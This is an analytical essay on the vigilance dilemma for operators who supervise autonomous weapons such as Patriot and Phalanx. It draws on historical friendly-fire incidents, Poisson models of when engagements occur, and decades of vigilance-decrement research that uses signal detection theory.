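# The vigilance dilemma for operators of autonomous weapons: constant attention or reaction when a target is selected

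## What the operator of a supervised autonomous weapon is asked to do

A supervised autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked in an email, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He was worried about the crews of Patriot, a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and at incoming missiles. He described their work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Patriot had shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq the year before.

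The email reached John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had known Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) treats the boredom and the panic as separate problems. Boredom wears down vigilance, which is sustained attention to a scene where rare events occur at unpredictable times. The panic is the crew's scramble to recover situation awareness, the knowledge of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The vigilance dilemma is the operator's choice between trying to pay full attention all the time, which people do badly, and relaxing until the weapon has picked a target and then reacting, which may leave only seconds to understand the scene.

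### Activation, engagement and the two modes

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that sets US policy on autonomy in weapons, defines the term in much the same way, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also explains what happens between activation and attack.

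Activation is the moment a person switches on or launches the weapon. Its sensors then measure such things as heat, movement, shape or radar emissions, and it applies force when the readings match a target profile, a general description such as the radar signature and speed of a type of missile. The person who activates the weapon has therefore accepted a description, and may never have seen the object that later matches it, which can be a friendly aircraft. An engagement is an attack on one target, and a wrong engagement is an attack on something that should not be attacked. The Pentagon's nearest term, "unintended engagement", also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

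Whether a person can still intervene after activation depends on the weapon's mode. In approval mode the weapon attacks only if the operator agrees, while in supervised mode it attacks unless the operator stops it. Many writers call these modes human "in the loop" and human "on the loop". *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) applies these terms specifically to the choice of targets and adds a third, "out of the loop", for cases in which nobody can monitor the weapon and halt it.

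These labels fit official categories only loosely. The Pentagon's "operator-supervised" weapons are those in supervised mode, but its "semi-autonomous" class is wider than approval mode because it also includes a homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft and cannot call back. Definitions of "autonomous" differ too. Scharre and Horowitz argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons, however defined, mostly did not yet exist, and warned against any definition broad enough to include large numbers of weapons already in service. The ICRC's definition is that broad and includes landmines, and the Pentagon's expressly covers supervised weapons.

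Thomas Sheridan's older ten-level scale of automation defines the boundary between the modes more exactly. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies it to air defence. At level five, which is approval mode, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, which is supervised mode, it gives the operator a restricted time to veto before it acts. This time is the veto window, which runs from the weapon's selection of a target to the last moment the operator can stop the attack. At level seven, the computer acts and then informs the operator. If the veto window is too short for the operator to use, level six becomes level seven in practice, even though the console still has a stop button.

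The modes also differ in what happens when an inattentive operator does nothing. In approval mode the weapon doesn't fire, so a real threat gets through, whereas in supervised mode the weapon fires even if it has selected the wrong target.

### How Patriot reaches a decision to fire

Patriot has both modes, which the Army calls semi-automatic and automatic. In either mode, the radar first searches the sky, detects an object and tracks it. The system then classifies the object, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The US Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* describes the next step, in which objects are sorted into unknown, friendly and hostile. Meanwhile the crew sit at consoles in a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station. They use information the radar cannot supply to judge whose the object is, whether it is a valid target, and whether the rules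 of engagement allow a shot.

In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the engagement before the missile launches, while in automatic mode the computer sends the launch command unless an operator halts it. After launch, the radar picks up the missile and opens a two-way data link with it. The computer steers the missile near the target, where the missile's own seeker takes over the search. Hawley's diagram of the cycle shows that an operator can also abort the missile in flight, so Patriot operators in automatic mode can still veto an engagement after launch, until some time before impact.

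The steps in the two modes look the same apart from one switch, but in semi-automatic mode the engagement cannot go ahead until the crew have decided. In automatic mode, the crew and the computer make their assessments at the same time, and the missile launches whether or not the crew have finished.

"Operator" also refers to several people. A tactical director and an assistant work at two more consoles in a battalion post, which is above the battery's control station in the chain of command, so a decision to stop may have to be relayed between posts before it takes effect.

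Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles, in which the computer fought the battle once authorized. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode, because Patriot worked in a lower and more crowded part of the sky, where mistaken identity was more likely. Crews switched to automatic when they faced Iraq's Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1991 because, Hawley writes, engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part directly. He thinks the mode's main defect is that it is all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence the computer's logic short of stopping it.

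After the 2003 shoot-downs, the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must consent to each engagement. Hawley described it in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) as a step back from fully automated operation. So a crew or a commander can change the mode. Sheridan calls moving between modes "trading" control, and for him the main issue is when to hand control to the computer and when to take it back. The vigilance dilemma concerns when to take it back.

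### Supervised weapons in service

Patriot is one of many defensive weapons with a supervised mode. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 states that had or were developing such weapons. All of them protected bases, ships or vehicles with people in them, and fired at objects such as missiles, rockets and aircraft. In October 2025 the ICRC similarly reported that militaries generally use autonomous weapons against military objects, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a human operator who can intervene supervises almost all of these weapons in real time, with mines the large exception.

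Loitering munitions, which fly a search pattern until they find something to attack, are harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives several cases in which the mode depends on policy as much as on engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which is approval mode. Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, can reportedly find and attack targets with no operator involved.

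| Weapon | What it attacks | The person's part after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot (land) and Aegis (ships), United States | Aircraft and missiles | Can stop an engagement in supervised mode; Patriot also has an approval mode |
| Close-in defences, such as the Dutch Goalkeeper | Incoming projectiles at short range | Can cancel or suspend an attack |
| Active protection systems for vehicles, such as the Russian Arena | Rockets and missiles fired at the vehicle | Can cancel or suspend an attack |
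| Altius loitering munition, United States | Targets it recognises in flight | Approves each attack, by the maker's account |
| Harpy loitering munition, Israel | Radars | None |
| V2U loitering munition, Russia | Targets its software selects | Reportedly none |

The dilemma applies to the first three rows. Nobody can veto a Harpy's choice of radar, so its operator's alertness after launch doesn't affect what it hits. The mix of weapons across the rows could change. The ICRC reports growing military interest in swarms, offensive loitering munitions and a wider range of targets, and it expects these trends to weaken the limits that militaries now observe.

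The ICRC cites Scharre and Horowitz for its statement that defensive systems let their users cancel or suspend an attack. But Scharre and Horowitz add that engagements are so short that operators may be unable to intervene before a wrong engagement happens, though they can shut the system down afterwards. Shutting it down may prevent a second mistake, but it comes too late to protect the first aircraft.

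Militaries use supervised mode where attacks arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The operator usually has little time to veto a shot either, because both decisions require understanding the same scene. If the weapon allows an abort in flight, the operator has some extra time.

### What is left for the person to do

Sheridan listed five functions that people keep when a machine runs a process: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. With a weapon, much of the planning and instructing comes before activation, when someone chooses the mode and the rules. The watch itself consists of monitoring and intervening. The weapon looks out for the enemy, so the operator has the narrower task of noticing when it has selected the wrong thing. Selections are rare, and nearly all of them are correct.

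No one seems to have checked beforehand that Patriot crews could do this. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army handled the human side of the system, found that designers and testers paid little explicit attention to which functions automation would leave to the crew, whether people could reasonably perform them, or how to train for them. The same questions can be overlooked under the US directive, which defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose design gives operators the ability to terminate engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. A designer can supply the button and the data link without establishing whether a person in the fifth hour of a quiet shift will press the button in time.

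The requirement can be put as a simple inequality. If W is the length of the veto window, a veto works only when

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ W.

An operator who has followed the scene closely needs almost no time for the first two terms, but one who looks up when an alarm sounds may use all of W on them.

### The dilemma as an argument

No single author is known to have coined the dilemma. Vane asked the question, and Sheridan's scale already contained the restricted veto. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) asks whether a weapon counts as under human control when its operator has very little time to overrule it, and holds that someone must spell out the conditions in which the operator can actually do so. Hawley comes nearest to stating the whole problem. He places current systems on what the literature calls the "dangerous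 middle ground" of automation, where the machine is not reliable enough to run without people and people are poor at stepping in. Put together, the parts make this argument:

1. The operator does not know when the weapon will next select a target, or which selection will be wrong.
2. The operator must therefore either keep full attention on the scene throughout the watch or turn full attention to it only when the weapon selects a target.
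3. People cannot keep full attention, for the length of a watch, on a scene in which almost nothing happens.
4. People who turn their full attention to the scene only after the weapon has selected a target often misread it or run out of time.
5. So the power to stop the weapon may not give the operator control over what it attacks.

Premise 1 depends on how long a weapon stays active before it attacks and how much warning its crew receives. A crew that knows a raid will arrive within ten minutes does not have Vane's problem. Testing premise 3 requires experiments on long watches, especially over a machine that is nearly always right. Hawley and colleagues cite research that puts the limit of effective visual attention at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people, but a limit measured on laboratory displays may not hold for a battery crew under threat of attack. The useful evidence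 on premise 4 is how long people take to regain their grasp of a situation, compared with the veto windows of real weapons, and how often they get it wrong.

Premise 2 is easy to overlook and may be the weakest. It assumes that an operator must either pay constant attention or react late and in a hurry. Short shifts, earlier warnings or a better division of work within the crew might offer a middle option, and trials could test whether they do.

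The conclusion includes the word "may" because even a sound account of human limits can't establish how often trained crews fail in practice. Only their record in exercises and combat can. The conclusion also doesn't imply that closer supervision is always safer. Hawley calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation", but he still wants high automation against a mass missile attack, where a crew that distrusts the machine and keeps interfering could be overwhelmed.

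## Why the operator cannot know when an attack will come

Unlike a soldier with a rifle, a person who activates an autonomous weapon system does not pick the moment to fire, because the attack begins only when something in the surroundings matches the target profile. According to the ICRC, users therefore "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

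*Target profiles* (2019), by Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons, compares two ways of applying force. A gunner with an ordinary artillery piece fires at a "where and when", having judged that the target is in that place at that time. A missile-defence system or a mine applies force to a "what", and the attack happens wherever and whenever something of that kind appears.

The timing of an attack is as hard to predict with a simple weapon as with a complicated one. An anti-vehicle mine that explodes under more than 150 kg follows a simple rule, but the soldier who laid it can't know which vehicle will set it off or when. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about software with fixed rules of the form "if x happens, do y". The user may know the rule perfectly and still not know when x will happen. The ICRC's *Autonomy,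 artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes knowing how a system works from knowing what will result from using it.

For the vigilance dilemma to arise, the operator must not know when an attack will come, not only at activation but even a minute before the weapon selects a target. A Patriot crew that has tracked an aircraft for several minutes has some notice that the computer may select it, while a sailor supervising a ship's gun may have none. The amount of notice depends partly on what triggers the engagement.

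### Enemy arrivals, harmless matches and machine errors

The most obvious trigger is a real target, and the enemy chooses when it arrives and has good reason to hide the timing. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's captain told reporters that he had no warning of a missile until a lookout saw it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The crew normally kept the ship's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles, in manual mode, and they were switching it to automatic when the first missile exploded. They had known about the jet but not that it would attack. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes the ship radioing it a second warning about a minute before the impact.

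Harmless things can also match a target profile. A weapon that attacks anything with the heat of a vehicle engine will attack any civilian cars in the area. Designers can narrow the profile, but as Article 36 points out, a very narrow one may miss real targets.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an automatic weapon caused an accident by firing at a harmless target. The British destroyer Exeter saw smoke on the Kuwaiti shore, where Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, and warned nearby ships of a probable missile. There was no enemy missile, but the battleship Missouri responded to the warning by firing chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. The frigate Jarrett had already set its Phalanx gun to engage automatically, and the gun locked on to the chaff and fired, hitting the Missouri with 20 mm rounds, as The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles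 In Intense Desert Storm Video* recounts.

In other cases a sensor or program reports a match that doesn't exist. Patriot and Aegis run on fixed rules, so engineers can usually trace such a mistake afterwards. Newer systems that learn from examples are harder to predict. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that these systems lose accuracy unpredictably in conditions unlike their training data, and that neither the system nor its operator can reliably flag the failure at the time. It gave the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly over Germany or Russia. The ICRC adds that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

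An operator supervises the weapon to catch machine errors and harmless objects that match the target profile. Intelligence is least likely to predict these triggers because intelligence officers watch the enemy. A list of returning aircraft may help a crew expect some harmless matches, but machine errors can happen at any time, and the fault that causes one can also corrupt the display the operator would need to notice it.

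### Engagements as a Poisson process

The simplest way to model this uncertainty is a Poisson process, the standard description of events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. Let r be the average number of engagements per day, and divide a watch of t days into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about rt/n of containing an engagement, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

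P(no engagement in time t) = exp(−rt).

Suppose now that the operator has already watched for a time s and nothing has happened. The chance of a further quiet period t is

exp(−r(s + t)) / exp(−rs) = exp(−rt).

Under this model, the chance of an attack in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the operator has already waited. An attack is just as likely after a month of silence as after an hour, so there is never a good moment to relax.

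If enemy arrivals, harmless matches and machine errors occur independently at rates a, h and m, their combined rate is r = a + h + m. Wrong engagements form their own Poisson process with rate h + m.

In this example with invented numbers, a battery engages a target once every 30 days on average. Three operators share the post, each taking one eight-hour shift a day. The veto window lasts 10 seconds, and 1 engagement in 50 is wrong.

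- The chance of any engagement in a given shift is 1 − exp(−1/90), or about 1.1%.
- Veto windows take up 10 seconds in every 30 days, which is about 4 millionths of the time.
- A wrong engagement occurs once every 1,500 days on average, or roughly every four years.
- Each operator is on duty for a third of the time and so meets a wrong engagement about once every 12 years.

An operator who serves for two years has about a 15% chance of encountering a wrong engagement. Most would never need to veto one, so they could not learn from experience what one looks like. Experiments on long watches also show that people are worse at detecting rare events.

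These results depend heavily on the rates. If the battery engaged something every three days and 1 engagement in 10 was wrong, each operator would see a wrong one about every three months.

The model also assumes that the operator knows r, but real crews have to estimate it. A crew that sees one engagement in its first month and none in its second can reasonably guess that the rate is closer to one every two months. A long quiet spell is therefore evidence that attacks on the post are rare. Operators who relax after weeks without an attack may be estimating the rate well, though they would be wrong to treat a low rate as zero.

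### Warnings, waves and short missions

Real attacks are often less random than this. A recent example is Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, on 23 June 2025, which General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described in his *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* (2025). The air-defence soldiers had deployed to the Middle East repeatedly for years without knowing when they would have to fight. On the morning of the attack, the US military began to receive signs that it was coming. Commanders moved most people off the base, leaving two Patriot batteries with about 44 soldiers. At sunset the crews received orders to point their launchers north. They expected to have about two minutes to respond once the missiles came. The attack began at around half past seven.

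The warning had narrowed the uncertainty from years to a single evening. For those hours the crews had good reason to think an attack was close, so they didn't have to keep up a constant watch against one that might never come. But they didn't know the exact minute, and they still had "only seconds to make complex decisions", as Caine said. The warning was also better than most defenders can count on. President Trump said he had approved Iran's plan, according to *Trump Said He OK'd Iran's Plan to Strike Al Udeid* (2025).

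An ordinary warning is vaguer. Suppose that in the invented example the battery is under warning one day in ten, and every engagement falls on one of those days. The chance of an engagement in a warned shift rises from 1.1% to about 10.5%, and in all other shifts it is zero. This helps the crew a lot, because it can concentrate its effort on a tenth of the time. But roughly nine in ten warned shifts would still pass without an engagement, and the crew could start to discount the warnings.

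Warnings of an enemy attack may indirectly help operators anticipate wrong engagements, because crews tend to turn on automatic modes when they expect an attack, as the Jarrett's crew had. Mistakes therefore tend to happen around the same time as real threats, when the crew is busiest. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg fired on friendly jets in the Red Sea while its radar display was filling with aircraft returning to their carrier and other contacts needed attention, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The crew had misidentified the jets, so this was not a failure of automatic mode, but a supervising operator would have faced the same crowded screen.

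Attacks also come in waves, and the time between waves can change. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 157 coordinated waves of missiles and drones in Russia's air campaign against Ukraine from September 2022 to mid-2025. By then the waves were coming about eight days apart, according to CSIS's *The New Salvo War*. In August 2025, during talks with the United States, the gap stretched to 38 days. CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes* attributes this to Moscow adjusting its attacks to the negotiations.

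That explanation may be right, but the long gap is weaker evidence than it looks. If waves followed a Poisson process with the 2025 average of 8.2 days between them, any one gap would have about a 1% chance of lasting 38 days or more, but the chance of at least one that long among the about thirty gaps in the year up to then would be roughly one in four. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI*, from late 2025, found no clear link between politics and the intensity of attacks apart from that August. The Poisson model may therefore be a fair approximation for the timing of whole waves.

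A Poisson process does not describe the arrival of individual drones. The analysis site Re:Russia calculates that Russia launched around 180 drones a day on average in the second half of 2025. A Poisson process with that average would hardly ever produce more than 230 in a day, yet Kyiv Dialogue recorded 596 on the night of 29 November. Once the first drones of a wave appear, the defenders know that many more are coming. Defenders can also use region and season to anticipate attacks, since Russia attacks western Ukraine less often and uses the winter to strike power and heating, as CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* describes.

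Short missions are a simpler way to limit the uncertainty. If a weapon is active for only twenty minutes, its operator doesn't have to predict when the attack will come, because they can watch the whole time. Hawley and colleagues thought people could keep up effective visual attention for about half an hour. Proposals to limit how long and over what area a weapon may operate rest on the same reasoning.

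### How the problem differs between weapons

The operator's problem varies with how much of this structure a particular weapon's crew can use.

| Weapon | What the crew can foresee | What stays unknown | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed air-defence battery | Likely periods of attack | The minute, and which friendly aircraft will match | Long quiet followed by a crowded few minutes |
| Ship's gun | Passage through dangerous waters | Nearly everything until just before impact | Too little time to veto |
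| Loitering munition over a set area | The area and the longest possible flight | What it will find there | Telling whether the object is a proper target |
| Swarm that engages often | A steady flow of selections | Which selections are wrong | Overload |

The original picture of a long wait best fits a fixed battery in a quiet place, such as Al Udeid, where crews waited for years. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* reports that by early 2026 Russia was sending more than 100 drones into Ukraine on about 20 nights a month, and Re:Russia put the average at 240 a day in March and April. A crew near a frequent target there would easily believe that an attack was coming that night. It would be more likely to suffer from tiredness and too many contacts at once.

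Operators of ships' guns get the least notice. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes such weapons as built to respond faster than a human can. In January 2024 the American destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile (Navy Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). At an assumed speed of 300 metres per second, the missile would have covered a nautical mile in about six seconds.

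With so little time, the most important decision is when to put the gun into automatic mode. The Stark's crew did it too late, and the Jarrett's gun was already in automatic when the chaff drifted past. At other times the gun can track harmless objects without firing at them. The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* describes a video in which a Phalanx turns to follow what looks like a passing airliner. Turning on automatic mode only under threat shortens the time in which the gun could fire at the wrong target, but someone has to predict the threat, which the Stark's crew could not do.

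With a loitering munition, the operator is usually less uncertain about when an attack will come than about what it will hit. The munition can stay in the air only as long as its fuel or battery lasts, and it usually destroys itself in its one attack, so an operator with a video link could watch the whole flight. It is harder to predict what the munition will find over land, where military and civilian vehicles may share a road. The target may be known in advance for Russia's Lancet, which Heller (2023), in the Harvard National Security Journal, describes as circling a set area and then attacking a "preselected target" without human intervention. If a person has picked out that particular object, the ICRC would not count the Lancet as autonomous, because its definition excludes locking on to a predefined target. The uncertainty is much greater for Russia's V2U, if it selects its own targets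 as reported.

With a swarm, attacks may come so often that their timing is no longer the problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 drones each select a target every ten minutes on average, giving the operator a selection to check every 30 seconds. If each check takes 20 seconds, there is nearly an even chance that another selection will arrive before the operator finishes. With the same error rate of 1 in 50, a wrong selection comes about every 25 minutes. That is often enough that the operator may recognise the signs, but each error must be found among about fifty selections while others are waiting.

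Research on long, quiet watches applies only partly to this job. Wohleber et al. (2019) tested 131 people on a simulation of controlling several drones. They note in *Vigilance and Automation* that such operators must switch their attention among several tasks, unlike people in a standard vigilance experiment. Designers can slow the pace of attacks by making the drones wait for approval. War on the Rocks describes a system in which the operator draws the search area, confirms each target the drones find and then authorises the attack. Requiring approval prevents a wrong attack from going ahead while the operator is busy with another, but twenty drones can then attack no faster than one person can check their targets.

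## Why attention fails during a long watch over a reliable machine

The third premise of the dilemma is that people cannot keep full attention for a whole watch when almost nothing happens. Experiments on this go back to 1943, when the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth studied the operators' working conditions and then imitated them in the laboratory, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

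### Mackworth's clock

Participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white face, one equal step every second, and had to report the occasional skipped step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one movement in a hundred. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

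In the two-hour watch that Mackworth reported in 1948, people missed about 16% of the skips in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. After that the miss rate hardly rose. This fall in detection during a watch is called the vigilance decrement. Most later studies that tracked it over time also found a steep early loss followed by a plateau or a gentler decline.

Mackworth's watchers missed about one skip in six while they were fresh, even though the task looks easy. At the end of two hours they missed just over one in four, so their attention had not collapsed at the half-hour limit that Hawley and colleagues cite.

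A half-hour break restored performance completely. Another group waited for a telephone message while watching the clock. They did worse overall, but improved sharply after an hour, when the message came and encouraged them to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) classes both the call and the break as conspicuous interruptions. It also reports that merely urging people to be attentive had no effect, so the ringing may have helped more than the message.

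Another group also watched a second board that showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger area after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to be on high alert then and to expect more skips, but their performance did not change. This suggests that warnings may not keep a crew alert, though a pretend aircraft on a board is a poor substitute for the intelligence that reached the Patriot crews at Al Udeid.

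Most early researchers counted misses, but a few also timed responses, and speed matters when an operator has only seconds to veto. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which responses slowed during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and sped up again after an interruption. In another, people detected the most signals and gave the fewest false reports when they responded fastest. A tired watcher is therefore likely to be slow as well as inaccurate.

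### Less able to see, or less willing to respond

A watcher who reports fewer skips after an hour may have become worse at seeing them or less willing to report one when unsure. Counting detections alone can't distinguish the two, since someone who reported a skip every second would never miss one. Signal detection theory distinguishes them by also counting false alarms, which are reports of a signal that was not there. Psychologists began applying it to vigilance in the early 1960s.

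Signal detection theory assumes that every event, whether signal or not, gives the watcher some amount of evidence, which varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. Signals give more evidence on average, but the curves for signals and non-signals overlap. The watcher sets a threshold and responds whenever the evidence passes it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres, and it is higher when the watcher is more reluctant to respond.

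d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The table applies the formulas to an invented watcher at the start of a watch and in three possible states an hour later.

| The watcher | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
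| Later, if less willing to respond | 75% | 2% | 2.73 | 0.69 |
| Later, if worse at telling signals from other events | 79% | 12% | 2.00 | 0.18 |
| Later, if not looking for a sixth of the time | 75% | 4% | 2.41 | 0.53 |

The reluctant watcher catches fewer signals but also raises fewer false alarms. The watcher's criterion for reporting a signal has almost quadrupled, while sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events, has barely changed. If sensitivity had fallen instead, false alarms would have increased.

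Someone who looks away is harder to diagnose, because the formulas give a mixture of lost sensitivity and added reluctance even though the person judges as well as ever when looking. Klein and Feltmate warn that such lapses are difficult to distinguish from real changes in both.

For the operator of a supervised weapon, the signal is a wrong engagement and the response is a veto. A false alarm is a veto that stops the weapon from hitting a real threat. A reluctant operator may notice that a track looks odd but let the engagement go ahead, whereas an inattentive one does not notice. The weapon fires in both cases, but an alert that draws the operator's eyes to the screen would help only the inattentive one.

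### What declines, and by how much

In 1963 two pairs of researchers applied signal detection theory to long watches and reached different conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers became more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less able to detect one. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute from 1963 to the present.

John Swets, one of the theory's developers, reviewed the experiments of the 1970s and concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter over time. Significant losses of sensitivity were less common and amounted to about 20%.

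The psychologist Raja Parasuraman then proposed that sensitivity falls in tasks where events come quickly and the watcher must compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, some listeners had to notice when a repeated tone became slightly louder, which required remembering its usual loudness, while others had to detect a tone inside a burst of noise, which did not. Sensitivity fell only among those who compared loudness at the faster pace. Hits and false alarms both declined in every version, as they would if everyone had become more reluctant to report a signal.

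In a 1995 meta-analysis, See and colleagues found that the problem was wider. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, in which sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71, measured in units of the statistical noise in each experiment. Most conditions showed some loss.

Watching an air-defence console on a quiet night is probably most like a slow task in which people judge symbols against a remembered standard. Only three of the 138 conditions were of that type, and their average loss was 0.78. In fifteen others, events were equally slow, but people had to notice when a physical feature, such as brightness, differed from a remembered standard. The average loss in those was 0.38. Three conditions are too few to support an estimate for air defence.

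Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of these losses were errors of measurement. Modern laboratory tasks tend to be short and easy, so people make hardly any false alarms. When people become more reluctant to report a target, their hits fall, but their false alarms are already too rare to fall much further.

A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a watcher starts with 90% hits and 1% false alarms, then becomes more cautious without losing sensitivity, so that hits drop to 70% and the true false-alarm rate drops to 0.1%. In blocks of 100 non-signals, the experimenter will typically count one false alarm early on and none later. Because d′ can't be calculated from a rate of zero, researchers often count half a false alarm instead, which gives 0.5%. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.61 to 3.10, although the true d′ is still 3.61.

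To test their argument, Thomson and colleagues asked two groups of people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. The second group also saw occasional lures, the names of animals without four legs, and these drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to the lures alone, people still became more reluctant to respond over time, but they did not get worse at telling targets from lures.

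Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates can create a spurious loss of sensitivity, but they reject the broader conclusion. Thomson and colleagues overlooked much of the older literature, in which Jane Mackworth and Taylor had found a loss of sensitivity even though most of their conditions produced many false alarms.

More recent work has tended to favour reluctance and lapses. One method varies the strength of the signals so that researchers can estimate sensitivity, reluctance and lapses separately. The first study to use it found that all three changed during the task, but Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies found robust evidence only for changes in reluctance and lapses. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue for analysing the decrement with signal detection theory. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) state their finding for one task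 in the title of a May conference presentation, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

The size of the decrement depends on how it is measured. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people's sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes between the first and last blocks of an 18-minute task, which is a large effect. But this kind of figure mostly reflects how consistently people decline, so a small loss can produce a large number if nearly everyone shares it.

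In Klein and Feltmate's own laboratory, sensitivity fell from 0.905 to 0.886 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Neither result can be converted into the share of wrong engagements that a Patriot operator would miss. Mackworth's ten percentage points are easier to picture, though they too come from a task with a clear signal every couple of minutes.

### Why people respond less as a watch goes on

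Operators may grow more reluctant to respond partly because they correctly infer that signals are rare. People who begin a session expecting frequent signals respond too readily, then adjust as they learn how rare the signals are. An analysis of 30 published studies, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, strongly supported this account. An operator who has rightly learned from a long quiet spell that attacks are rare will therefore be slower to believe that the next odd track is a mistake.

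This does not explain lapses, for which there are several rival accounts. They differ in what they predict about breaks and incentives.

| Explanation | Why attention falls | What a break should do | What an incentive should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of mental effort | Help, if it allows real rest | Help for a while, at the cost of faster depletion |
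| Mind-wandering | The task is too monotonous to hold attention | Help even if brief, by breaking the monotony | Help if it makes the task more engaging |
| More rewarding thoughts | Other uses of attention come to seem more worthwhile than the watch | Help only if the watch seems worth more afterwards | Help for as long as the reward is large enough |

Mackworth's telephone call is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the depletion theory, because people improved sharply without having rested. Yet his danger-area warning should have made the watch seem more worthwhile, and it had no effect. In the 18-minute experiment, regular feedback on performance cut the loss of sensitivity from 1.09 to 0.40. Feedback gives people a reason to care about the next signal, though it isn't the same as payment. Some loss remained, which suggests that motivation explains at most part of the decline.

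In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people responded to a stream of items and had to hold back when a rare one appeared. Their success at holding back fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks in a demanding version of the task, but stayed at about 65% in an easier version. This favours depletion over monotony as the main cause, since monotony should produce a steeper decline in the easier version. However, people in this kind of task press a key almost continuously, while an operator may do nothing for hours.

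A hybrid account called resource control holds that the total supply of attention stays the same, but people gradually lose the executive control that keeps it on the task, so more of it drifts to their own thoughts. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that vigilance and executive control decline together. But the correlations between the individual declines were small, and the study's measures of how fast each person declined were unreliable. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025) cites evidence from a large military sample that thoughts wander more as performance drops, though this correlation can't show whether the wandering caused the errors.

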